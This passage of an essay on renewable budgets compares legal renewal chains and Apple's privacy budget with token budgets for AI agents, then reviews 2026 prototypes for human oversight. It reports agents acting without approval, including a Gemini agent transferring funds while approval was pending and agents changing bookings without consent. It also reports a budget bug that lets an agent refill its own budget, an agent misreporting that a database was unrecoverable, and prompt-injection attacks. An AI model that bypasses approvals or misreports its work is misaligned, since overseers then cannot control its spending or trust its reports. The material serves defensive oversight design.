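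The Court of Justice in Luxembourg ruled in January 2012 that the chain was not unlawful in itself. A large employer always has somebody on leave, and the Court accepted that such an employer may use temporary contracts even when its need for stand-ins is permanent. Solicitors Journal's *Successive renewal of short-term contracts not always unlawful, court rules* called this a more employer-friendly approach. But the Court left the outcome of Kücük's case to the German courts, as Brightmine's *Kücük v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen [2012] IRLR 697 ECJ* (2012) notes. Those courts had to consider all the circumstances of the renewals, including the number and total length of the contracts, so a valid reason for the 13th contract was necessary but might not be enough.

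Germany's Federal Labour Court applied this in July 2012. It held that 13 contracts over more than 11 years suggested abuse, and sent the case back so that the employer could try to explain them. The same day, it found no such sign in a case with four contracts over seven years and nine months. In 2016 it set rough thresholds, so a chain of more than ten years or more than 15 extensions now counts as a sign of abuse that the employer has to rebut. German judges started from a rule about reasons and ended up adding something close to a cumulative cap.

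The Luxembourg court has been stricter when the reason for renewal is doubtful. In 2016 it ruled on the case of Ms López, a nurse in Madrid whose employer had renewed her appointment seven times in identical terms. Spanish law did not limit the number of renewals or their total duration, so her only protection was the requirement that each renewal have an objective reason. The Court accepted temporary appointments for temporary needs, but not for filling a standing shortage of nurses.

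Agence Europe reports that other Madrid health workers stayed for years in posts that their employer should have opened to competition within a set period. Some had only one appointment, which continued because the employer did nothing. The Court ruled in 2020 that this could still count as a succession of fixed-term jobs. Otherwise, an employer could have avoided the rules on renewal by never formally renewing an appointment.

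Together, these rulings don't give a clear test. In a study of how EU rulings affect national labour law, de la Porte calls the rulings on successive contracts "a zone of legal uncertainty". There is also no count of how often employers let temporary contracts expire, because a worker who leaves at the end of one contract seldom has a reason to go to court.

### The same reasons, month after month

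The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with renewals of pretrial detention. Many countries let a judge keep a suspect in jail before trial for a limited period and then extend that period. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles the suspect to a trial within a reasonable time or to release in the meantime.

*Letellier v. France* (1991) concerned a woman whom French courts held for two years and nine months on suspicion of being an accessory to her husband's murder. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that detention always requires reasonable suspicion. After a certain time, judges must also have other relevant and sufficient grounds, such as a risk that the suspect will flee or pressure witnesses, and the authorities must pursue the case with special diligence. In *Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016), the court ruled that judges need grounds beyond suspicion from their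 first decision on detention.

Such grounds can weaken even if the judge was right at the start. The French courts had feared that Letellier would influence witnesses. The Strasbourg court accepted that this risk might have been real at first, but found that it had faded and then disappeared. Once investigators have taken a witness's statement, a suspect has less to gain by intimidating the witness.

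The risk of flight can also shrink during detention. In *Neumeister v. Austria* (1968), the court reasoned that a suspect who expects time served to count towards the sentence has less reason to flee as that time grows. A suspect expecting five years in prison would avoid 59 months by fleeing after one month in jail, but only 24 months by fleeing after three years. Each extension increases the harm of holding someone who has not been convicted.

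If a judge repeats the same sentence in every detention order, nobody can check whether the judge weighed what had changed since the last one. In *Mansur v. Turkey* (1995), a Turkish court had kept the applicant in jail through a series of orders that nearly always used the same stereotyped words. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the orders didn't justify holding him for so long. It didn't need to decide whether he was harmless.

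The Convention sets no maximum length of detention. In *W. v. Switzerland* (1993), the court rejected the idea that Article 5 implies one, and by a narrow majority accepted four years of detention in a complicated fraud case. Some national laws set a limit. The court's rulings also come late, often after the detention is over. They don't show how often judges refuse to extend detention, because suspects who are released early have little reason to complain to the court.

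### A privacy limit that refilled every day

Apple's case is the closest of the four to a token budget, because software granted the renewals. In 2016 the company announced that it would collect some data from users' devices using *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise so that no single report reveals much about anyone. Apple wanted to learn, for example, which emoji are popular without learning which ones a particular person uses.

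Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss. Suppose a device reports whether its owner uses a certain emoji, but reports correctly 73 per cent of the time. A "yes" is then 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, times as likely from someone who uses the emoji as from someone who doesn't. The method requires this ratio never to exceed e^ε, where e is about 2.718, so here ε is about 1. An observer who began with even odds would be 73 per cent sure of the reported answer after one report.

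Now the device sends a second report with fresh noise. If both are "yes", the ratios multiply:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The losses therefore add, so two reports with an ε of 1 can make the observer 88 per cent sure, and five more than 99 per cent sure. The sum is a worst case. Sharper rules give a lower total for many small losses, but that total also keeps rising as the reports continue.

Apple therefore limited how much privacy loss each device could incur. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the code of macOS Sierra, Apple's desktop system, to learn how the limit worked, and reported the results in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). The loss for each piece of data was 1 or 2. The system allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day across the four uses Apple had first announced, and it renewed this budget daily. The total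 could therefore reach 480 in the 30 days after a user opted in, and 5,840 in a year, without exceeding the limit on any day.

Apple disputed the analysis in a response to the magazine *Wired*, objecting to adding up losses across different kinds of data. It also said that it kept no identifiers that would let it link a person's reports from different days and combine them. That is a reasonable defence, but it depends on Apple handling the data as promised, and Apple had presented differential privacy as protecting users even from Apple itself.

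In December 2017, Apple published more details, including an ε of 4 for emoji with one report a day, and said it deleted reports within three months. This made the daily limit public but added no lifetime limit. At 4 a day, the worst-case total for emoji alone is 1,460 after a year.

Repeated collection doesn't have to reveal more each time. RAPPOR, a system Google introduced for its Chrome browser in 2014, chooses a noisy answer once, stores it, and bases all later reports on it. If the true value never changes, even thousands of reports can't reveal more than the stored answer would. This protection depends on the device keeping the stored answer from one period to the next.

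### What the four records have in common

| | US emergencies | Successive EU contracts | Detention before trial | Apple's privacy budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone renews | Emergency powers, for a year | A temporary job | A suspect's detention | A daily allowance of privacy loss |
| Who decides | The president | The employer; a court if the worker sues | A judge; the Strasbourg court much later | Software |
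| If nobody acts | The powers lapse | The job should end, though some run on | The suspect should go free | The allowance refills |
| How often renewal fails | 44 renewals and one revocation in the year to June 2026, with five unclear | No overall count | No overall count | Never, while the user stays opted in |
| Limit on the total | None | Only where national law or courts set one | None in the Convention; some national laws set one | No published lifetime limit |

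An expiry date doesn't guarantee an end. US national emergencies lapse unless the president renews them, yet the oldest has lasted 47 years. Renewal takes so little effort that the requirement ends few emergencies except those everyone has forgotten. Apple's limit was weaker still, because it refilled automatically.

Chains seem more likely to end when the reason for renewing them can stop being true and when someone other than the person who wants the renewal checks it. A risk to witnesses disappears once they have testified, and a court can check whether they have. Relations with a hostile government can stay abnormal for half a century, and the president who cites them also judges whether they are still abnormal. The shop owner's reason, "the checkout could still be faster", resembles the one in the Iran notice because it will be true after every episode.

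Even if each renewal has a true reason, and the reasons change, the total may have no limit. Each of Kücük's 13 contracts covered a real absence, and they came into question only when a court considered them together. Venture capitalists who finance in stages also look at the total, but they have their own money at stake, whereas presidents and employers often shift much of the burden of a renewal onto other people.

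People study these four well-known cases because renewal went on for a long time, so they can't show how often renewal becomes routine. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one rule. But they do show that a limit doesn't always hold just because somebody has to renew it.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Emergency powers and detention affect people who want them to stop, and some of those people can sue. An agent that keeps tuning a checkout mostly costs its owner money, and she also approves its renewals, so nobody else has a reason to challenge the thirteenth one in court. But she can refuse a renewal much more easily than a president can, because she can resume a saved session later. A president who lets sanctions lapse may release property that he can't freeze again.

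The quantity that adds up is also different. Tokens are used up, and the owner can see the total on her bill, but privacy loss builds up unseen, and no later refusal reverses it. In this respect it is more like the cumulative risk that a persistent agent gets around its restrictions. However, the bounds on privacy loss add up by a theorem, while the risk from an agent depends on how it behaves, and the owner may be able to reduce that risk between episodes by repairing a weakness.

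The speed of renewal also matters. A president renews an emergency once a year, so 47 renewals take 47 years, but a script can grant an agent 47 budgets overnight, long before anything like a court could review them. In employment law, a worker who challenges a chain of temporary contracts usually wants a permanent job, and if a German court finds that the employer abused those contracts, the worker gets one. But an owner who decides that her agent's chain has gone on too long wants it to end.

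## Designs for renewals that can be refused

To end a chain of runs, an owner needs software that stops when she refuses a renewal, and she needs to recognize when she should refuse. Three prototypes from 2026 deal mainly with the software. None of their experiments includes a person deciding whether to renew an agent's budget, so advice on designing that decision rests on argument and on evidence from similar decisions.

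### Agent Contracts

In late 2025, two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, open with this case, in which the engineers had set no budget and no condition for stopping. Their remedy is a contract for each piece of agent work, enforced by software outside the model. It has seven parts:

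| Part | What it fixes | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the agent receives | The shop's code and the benchmark |
| Output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A working checkout and a report |
| Skills | The tools it may use | Editing code, but not making payments |
| Resources | Limits on tokens, calls, rounds or money | One million tokens |
| Time | A start and a maximum duration | Eight hours from 10 p.m. |
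| Success criteria | Weighted conditions and a pass mark | Below 120 milliseconds, tests passing |
| Termination conditions | Events that end the work regardless | Tokens used up, or the owner cancels |

In Ye and Tan's framework, a contract starts as a draft, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. A contract that has ended cannot become active again, so an owner who wants more work has to draft a new one. The framework does not track how many contracts she has already drafted. Ye and Tan leave human approval, and milestones for agents that run continuously, to future work.

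Their rule for delegation is more useful for limiting a chain. When an agent gives parts of its job to helpers, the helpers' budgets can't add up to more than its own. Suppose the shop's agent keeps 100,000 of its million tokens in reserve and gives three helpers 300,000 each. It can't fund a fourth unless one of the three finishes early and returns its unused tokens. The same rule could work across time. If the owner wrote one contract for five million tokens and treated each episode as a subcontract for one million, the software would reject a sixth episode.

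Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest, one agent wrote a program and another tested it and approved it or sent it back. The pair attempted 70 problems twice, once under a contract that limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the contract, they used an average of 3,461 tokens instead of 34,606, and the variance was 525 times smaller. They solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. That difference could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

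The token cap itself probably caused little of this difference, because average use was far below 50,000 tokens. The agents under contract also had fewer rounds and saw a running balance. Without the contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few runs with very high token use must account for much of the difference.

In the second experiment, researcher, analyst and reporter agents shared 100,000 tokens to work on 50 topics. Their allocations never exceeded the total, as the software's check guarantees, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the software halted it. The software can count a model call's tokens only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not an overrun in the current one.

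The other two experiments were smaller. In 24 exercises in crisis communication, agents with contracts used 23 per cent fewer tokens with no detectable loss of quality, and one agent without a contract got stuck in an evaluation loop and never submitted anything. In the other experiment, a model solved 70 per cent of 50 logic puzzles with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86 per cent with medium reasoning and 90 seconds. Larger budgets can therefore improve the work, so a design that refused every renewal would be a poor one.

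### Concordat

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) takes a different approach. It presents a Python library that tracks what stage a job has reached and offers the model only the tools for that stage. For example, an agent that handles refunds first verifies the customer and then proposes an amount. The only step left is approval, which the model can request but not grant. The software shows the proposed refund to an approver, and a rejection ends the job without a refund.

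A renewal could work the same way. After using its million tokens, the shop's agent could request another million and would have no tools until the owner answered. But the developer supplies the "approver" function in Concordat and could write one that always returns yes. The library does stop anyone who adapts an existing agent from turning a human step into an ordinary one.

Concordat also splits budgets when one agent hands work to another. If an agent with 600,000 tokens left gives a helper 200,000, the software subtracts them and the agent keeps 400,000. Version 0.0.3 had a fault here, because it accepted negative amounts. Giving a helper −200,000 tokens left the parent with

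600,000 − (−200,000) = 800,000.

An agent that could choose the amount could have renewed its own budget this way, without any renewal decision. The same version let runs continue after they had spent their dollar budget. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults.

Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before the agent changes a booking, and the simulated customers were instructed to push back the first time the agent asked. A standard agent made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent never did, but this result was guaranteed because the measure of violations used the same test for a "yes" as the software that withheld the tools. The results for task success are more informative. The Concordat agent passed 22 tasks to the standard agent's 20 with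 gpt-4.1, and 105 runs to its 112 with Haiku, and neither difference was statistically significant.

When customers were cooperative, the standard agent didn't break the rule either. Such a trial puts no pressure on the agent to ignore a refusal, so an owner could easily conclude from it, without good evidence, that her agent respects refusals. Scores based on results can also hide the problem. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks because the booking ended up correct.

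### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against outsiders who run up an agent's bill, for instance by feeding it enormous tool results or false errors that make it retry. Before work begins, a trusted program called the host divides the job into fixed subtasks. Each subtask gets a single budget, based on what ordinary runs have needed. Retrying, restarting, replanning or renaming a subtask doesn't give it a new budget.

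Before releasing the next budget, the host checks the result in the underlying records, such as an order database, rather than relying on the agent's claim that it has finished. If the result passes, the host issues a certificate that makes the next subtask eligible for its own budget but provides no further budget for the completed one.

A failed subtask can draw on a recovery pool that holds 10 per cent of the run's total tokens, allows three attempts across the whole run, and is never refilled.

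Chen and colleagues compared this system with an agent that had the same subtasks but no such budgets, on 127 customer-service and similar tasks. Without an attack, both succeeded 76 per cent of the time with a Qwen model. With a DeepSeek model, the new system succeeded 86 per cent of the time and the ordinary agent 83 per cent. When an attacker added 512 kilobytes of text to a tool result, the new system cut Qwen's token use from 912,800 to about 211,000 but lowered its success rate by three percentage points. Under the heaviest version of another attack, in which unwanted text built up in the conversation, the new system's success rate fell to 43 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the ordinary agent.

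The most relevant result for renewal is that the recovery pool raised success rates under all three kinds of attack, from 21, 23 and 31 per cent without it to 58, 64 and 55 per cent with it. The agents used less than 40 per cent of the pool. A small second grant with a fixed total thus saved many tasks that would have failed under a single strict budget. These runs were all under attack, so the gain in ordinary work may be much smaller.

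"Keep lowering the checkout delay" has no endpoint that can be certified, but the owner could set a series of targets, such as 140, 125 and 115 milliseconds, on a benchmark that the agent can't edit. The shop's first three episodes ended at 135, 121 and 116 milliseconds. The first two results meet their targets, so each would release another budget. The third misses by a millisecond, so the chain would end there unless a recovery attempt closed the gap.

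### How long a bad run lasts

Most renewal decisions are made without a certificate, so the length of a bad run depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer has, as before, a chance *q* of catching a bad run at each renewal, the run lasts 1/*q* budgets on average and has a (1 − *q*)¹⁰ chance of surviving ten renewals.

If each episode also carries a 1 per cent risk of serious harm, the risk over ten episodes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. For a chain of uncertain length, let *H* be the chance that harm happens before the reviewer ends it. Either harm happens in the current episode, or the episode passes safely, the reviewer misses the problem, and the prospects are the same as before:

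*H* = 0.01 + 0.99(1 − *q*)*H*, which gives *H* = 0.01/(1 − 0.99(1 − *q*)).

The table also shows the effect of a cumulative cap of five budgets.

| Chance of catching the run at each renewal | Average budgets, no cap | Survives ten renewals, no cap | Serious harm, no cap | Average budgets, cap of five | Serious harm, cap of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 0.136 | 7.4 | 23% | 6.9% | 3.8 | 3.7% |
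| 0.05 | 20 | 60% | 16.8% | 4.5 | 4.4% |

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the two lower rates are based on testers' approvals of dangerous commands, overall and late in long sessions. Those approvals were decisions about single actions, and nobody knows the rates for renewals.

The table's figures also depend on decisions being independent, which is optimistic when one person makes all of them. Suppose half of all reviewers never notice this kind of problem, and the other half catch it with probability 0.272 at each renewal. The average is still 0.136. If a new reviewer is drawn at random for each renewal, 23 per cent of bad runs survive ten renewals. If each run keeps its first reviewer, 52 per cent survive, because the reviewers who never notice the problem let every bad run continue.

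### Stopping when nobody answers

The simplest protection is to treat a lack of response as a refusal. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper, suggested that agents periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets a similar standard for consequential actions, under which an agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build* add that an operator's absence never counts as permission.

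The software has to enforce this, because an agent may treat a request as a grant. In *Bank-World* (2026), a simulated bank for testing agents, a Gemini agent had a manager's approval to release $43,650. It then found evidence for a larger sum, asked for approval of $51,800, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the money anyway. The manager approved the larger sum about three minutes later, so a record showing only amounts and approvals would have looked normal. The benchmark gave the run no credit.

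A limit can also change after the agent has read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. If the shop's owner withdraws a renewal at noon, the software needs to check whether the renewal still stands before the agent's next call, not the next morning.

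Stopping an agent leaves it idle and can leave its work in a bad state. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends slowing an agent down and asking for approval over shutting it off, so that it can keep completing tasks. That suits a customer-service agent with people waiting, but it suits the checkout less well, since an agent that does useless work more slowly is still wasting its budget. A better compromise there is to reserve perhaps 50,000 tokens of each budget, which the agent may use only to restore a working checkout.

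### A cap that renewals can't raise

A cumulative cap matters most when review is poor. In the table, lowering *q* from 0.136 to 0.05 raises the risk of harm by ten percentage points with no cap, but by less than one point with a cap of five.

To enforce such a cap, the software has to keep a running total, which many budget systems don't do. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol in which one agent gives another a digital credential with a spending ceiling, for example 50 cents, but leaves it to other software to add up what the agent has spent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants one item and authorises two agents to buy one each. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, each agent should reserve its share of the common total before spending anything. Otherwise two of the shop's agents could both find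 the last 100,000 tokens available and try to use them.

An exception can also turn into a new limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a payment system that prevents this. An agent with limits of $5,000 and $25,000 may propose a $50,000 payment, and two people can approve it, but the old limits still apply to the next proposal. Similarly, an owner can grant one extra episode for an urgent repair without raising the cap for the whole chain.

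The drawback is that she has to choose the cap when she knows least about the job. A cap of five will end some chains whose sixth episode would have been worth several times its budget. And if the person who grants renewals can also raise the cap, the cap is just another soft budget. In a company, a finance manager could have the power to raise it instead. An owner working alone could use a prepaid account, which at least makes her stop and add money. She also has to count a new goal with the same purpose as part of the old chain, as Chen and colleagues do when they ignore a subtask's new name.

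### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer who sees only the latest request can't tell that the last three forecasts were wrong. Here is a possible record for the checkout, with invented forecasts beside the results from earlier episodes.

| Renewal | Saving the agent forecast | Saving achieved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 milliseconds | 14 milliseconds |
| Second | 10 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
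| Third | 8 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |

If the agent now forecasts another 8 milliseconds, the last two rows suggest that the owner will get between 2 and 4. She should take the measurements from her own benchmark and the spending figures from the bill. According to UT Austin's slides for developers, an agent's own report is not evidence. In an example cited there, an agent wrongly claimed that a deleted database couldn't be restored. The risk of keeping a record is that she dismisses a new plan because the old ones failed.

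The record should also include refused requests. A refusal should stand until something has changed, because an agent that can keep asking may eventually get a bad request approved. If a reviewer refuses a bad request 90 per cent of the time, the agent has a 65 per cent chance of at least one approval in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a scheme that makes repeated requests progressively harder. It covers permissions instead of tokens, and they haven't tested it with real agents. Each temporary permission uses up part of an agent's budget, and every earlier request, including refused ones, increases the amount deducted for the next. In their worked example, the multiplier on that amount rises from 1.16 for the first request in a burst to 2.97 for the eighth. The effect of each request halves every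 30 minutes, so it would be negligible by the time an agent made its next daily renewal request. For budgets like the shop's, the effect would have to last for weeks.

Requiring a larger benefit at each renewal could make an owner abandon a half-finished migration that is still worth completing. She can avoid this by asking for stronger evidence instead, much as human-rights judges expect fresh grounds for continued detention. A forecast might be enough for the first renewal. For the second, she could require the agent to demonstrate the idea on a copy of the site, and for the third, she could require another engineer to confirm the result. A nearly finished migration would pass easily, unlike a vague promise of a breakthrough. However, the demonstrations use tokens, and some good ideas are hard to demonstrate without using many.

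### Who reviews, and how often

In most agent software, the reviewer is also the person who wants the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this double role is one reason oversight fails, and recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. Experiments on escalation give only mixed support for the idea that people overfund their own projects. The 52 per cent figure above is a better argument for a fresh reviewer, since somebody new may notice what the last person kept missing.

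But a newcomer also knows less about the work. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who hand tasks to automated systems lose the skills and awareness they need to step in, and a reviewer who looks at the checkout once a month lacks both from the start. If a small shop has nobody else to ask, the owner could write down, before the first episode, what result would make her stop, and hold her later decisions to that.

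Reviewers' limited attention is also a reason to ask them less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a supply that every request uses up, so a reviewer has less of it for each request at five hundred a day than at five. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do.

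Parkinson and colleagues combine an agent's requests so that the owner has fewer decisions to make. In their simulated attack, a malicious instruction leads an agent to ask for access to one private code repository after another. The owner gets a single request covering 22 repositories, during a job that only involved summarising public issues. This would be much easier for her to refuse than 22 separate prompts. The explanation she reads comes from the system's records, because the attacker may control what the agent says.

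When each approval covers more work, more can happen between reviews. AWS recommends separate limits for each cycle of work, each task and each day, which reduces this problem without adding approval requests. The shop's agent could have a million tokens per episode but stop automatically if one attempt uses more than 100,000. The owner would then review a whole episode at a time, and a runaway test would still end early.

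### What passes to the next episode

Chen and colleagues replace the conversation from each finished subtask with a short handoff of verified facts and remaining duties, and keep the full transcript in an audit log. The handoff reduces cost and keeps planted text out of later work, but the checkout agent might lose a half-formed idea that would have been useful.

Notes, permissions and approvals don't have to carry over together. An owner who wants good work from the next episode has reason to keep the notes, especially those on failed attempts. Permissions and approvals can instead expire. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, permission to write to a repository lasts at most 20 minutes and permission to read it at most 60. In UT Austin's slides, an approval covers one exact action and lasts 15 minutes. Under rules like these, the shop's agent would have to ask again before changing the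 live payment code, even if the owner had just granted another million tokens.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove what the agent learned by using it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore bar an agent that has handled both untrusted text and private data from publishing anything until its context is discarded, even after its permission to read the data expires. They also warn that an owner may make permissions permanent because the agent keeps needing them. Each permanent permission may be reasonable on its own, but together they can give the agent far more access than the owner would have granted at the start.

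### Planting requests that deserve a refusal

Shavit and colleagues listed as an open question how human oversight should be evaluated. An organisation can partly evaluate its oversight of renewals by planting requests that ought to be refused and checking whether reviewers refuse them, much as researchers planted dangerous commands in the study of testers.

A company with many agents can test its reviewers by having somebody outside the review team alter real renewal requests so that a rule written beforehand requires refusal. For example, the benchmark log could show no improvement for three episodes, the agent could have edited the benchmark, or the total could exceed the cap. Some of the altered requests should have polished, reassuring summaries, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to write such summaries.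 The reviewers know that tests happen but not when, and approving a planted request does not start another run. The company also has to check how reviewers treat good requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones.

If reviewers miss bad requests at a rate *m*, the chance that they refuse all *n* planted bad requests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For *m* = 0.05 and *n* = 59, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. A company whose reviewers refuse 59 out of 59 can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that their miss rate is below 5 per cent. If they miss one, the company needs 93 planted requests to support the same claim. Refusing ten out of ten shows only, with the same confidence, that the miss rate is below about 26 per cent.

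These numbers are hard for a single owner to reach. If she gets one request a day and one in ten is planted, 59 tests take more than a year and a half. A company can pool its reviewers' results, but the average may hide a reviewer who approves everything. The results also cover only the kinds of fault that the company thought to plant.

A low refusal rate can't replace this test because it doesn't show how many bad requests the reviewer approved. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 2 of 100 requests. The first received two bad requests and refused both, while the second received 40 and approved 38. AWS advises loosening the specification when a workflow always passes its checkpoints, which would be sensible under the first reviewer but reckless under the second. Planting bad requests would reveal the difference within a few weeks.

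The test should continue after the reviewer clicks "refuse". For a few real runs that are due to end anyway, the company can check the next day's bill to see whether the agent, one of its helpers or a forgotten script used more tokens on the same objective.
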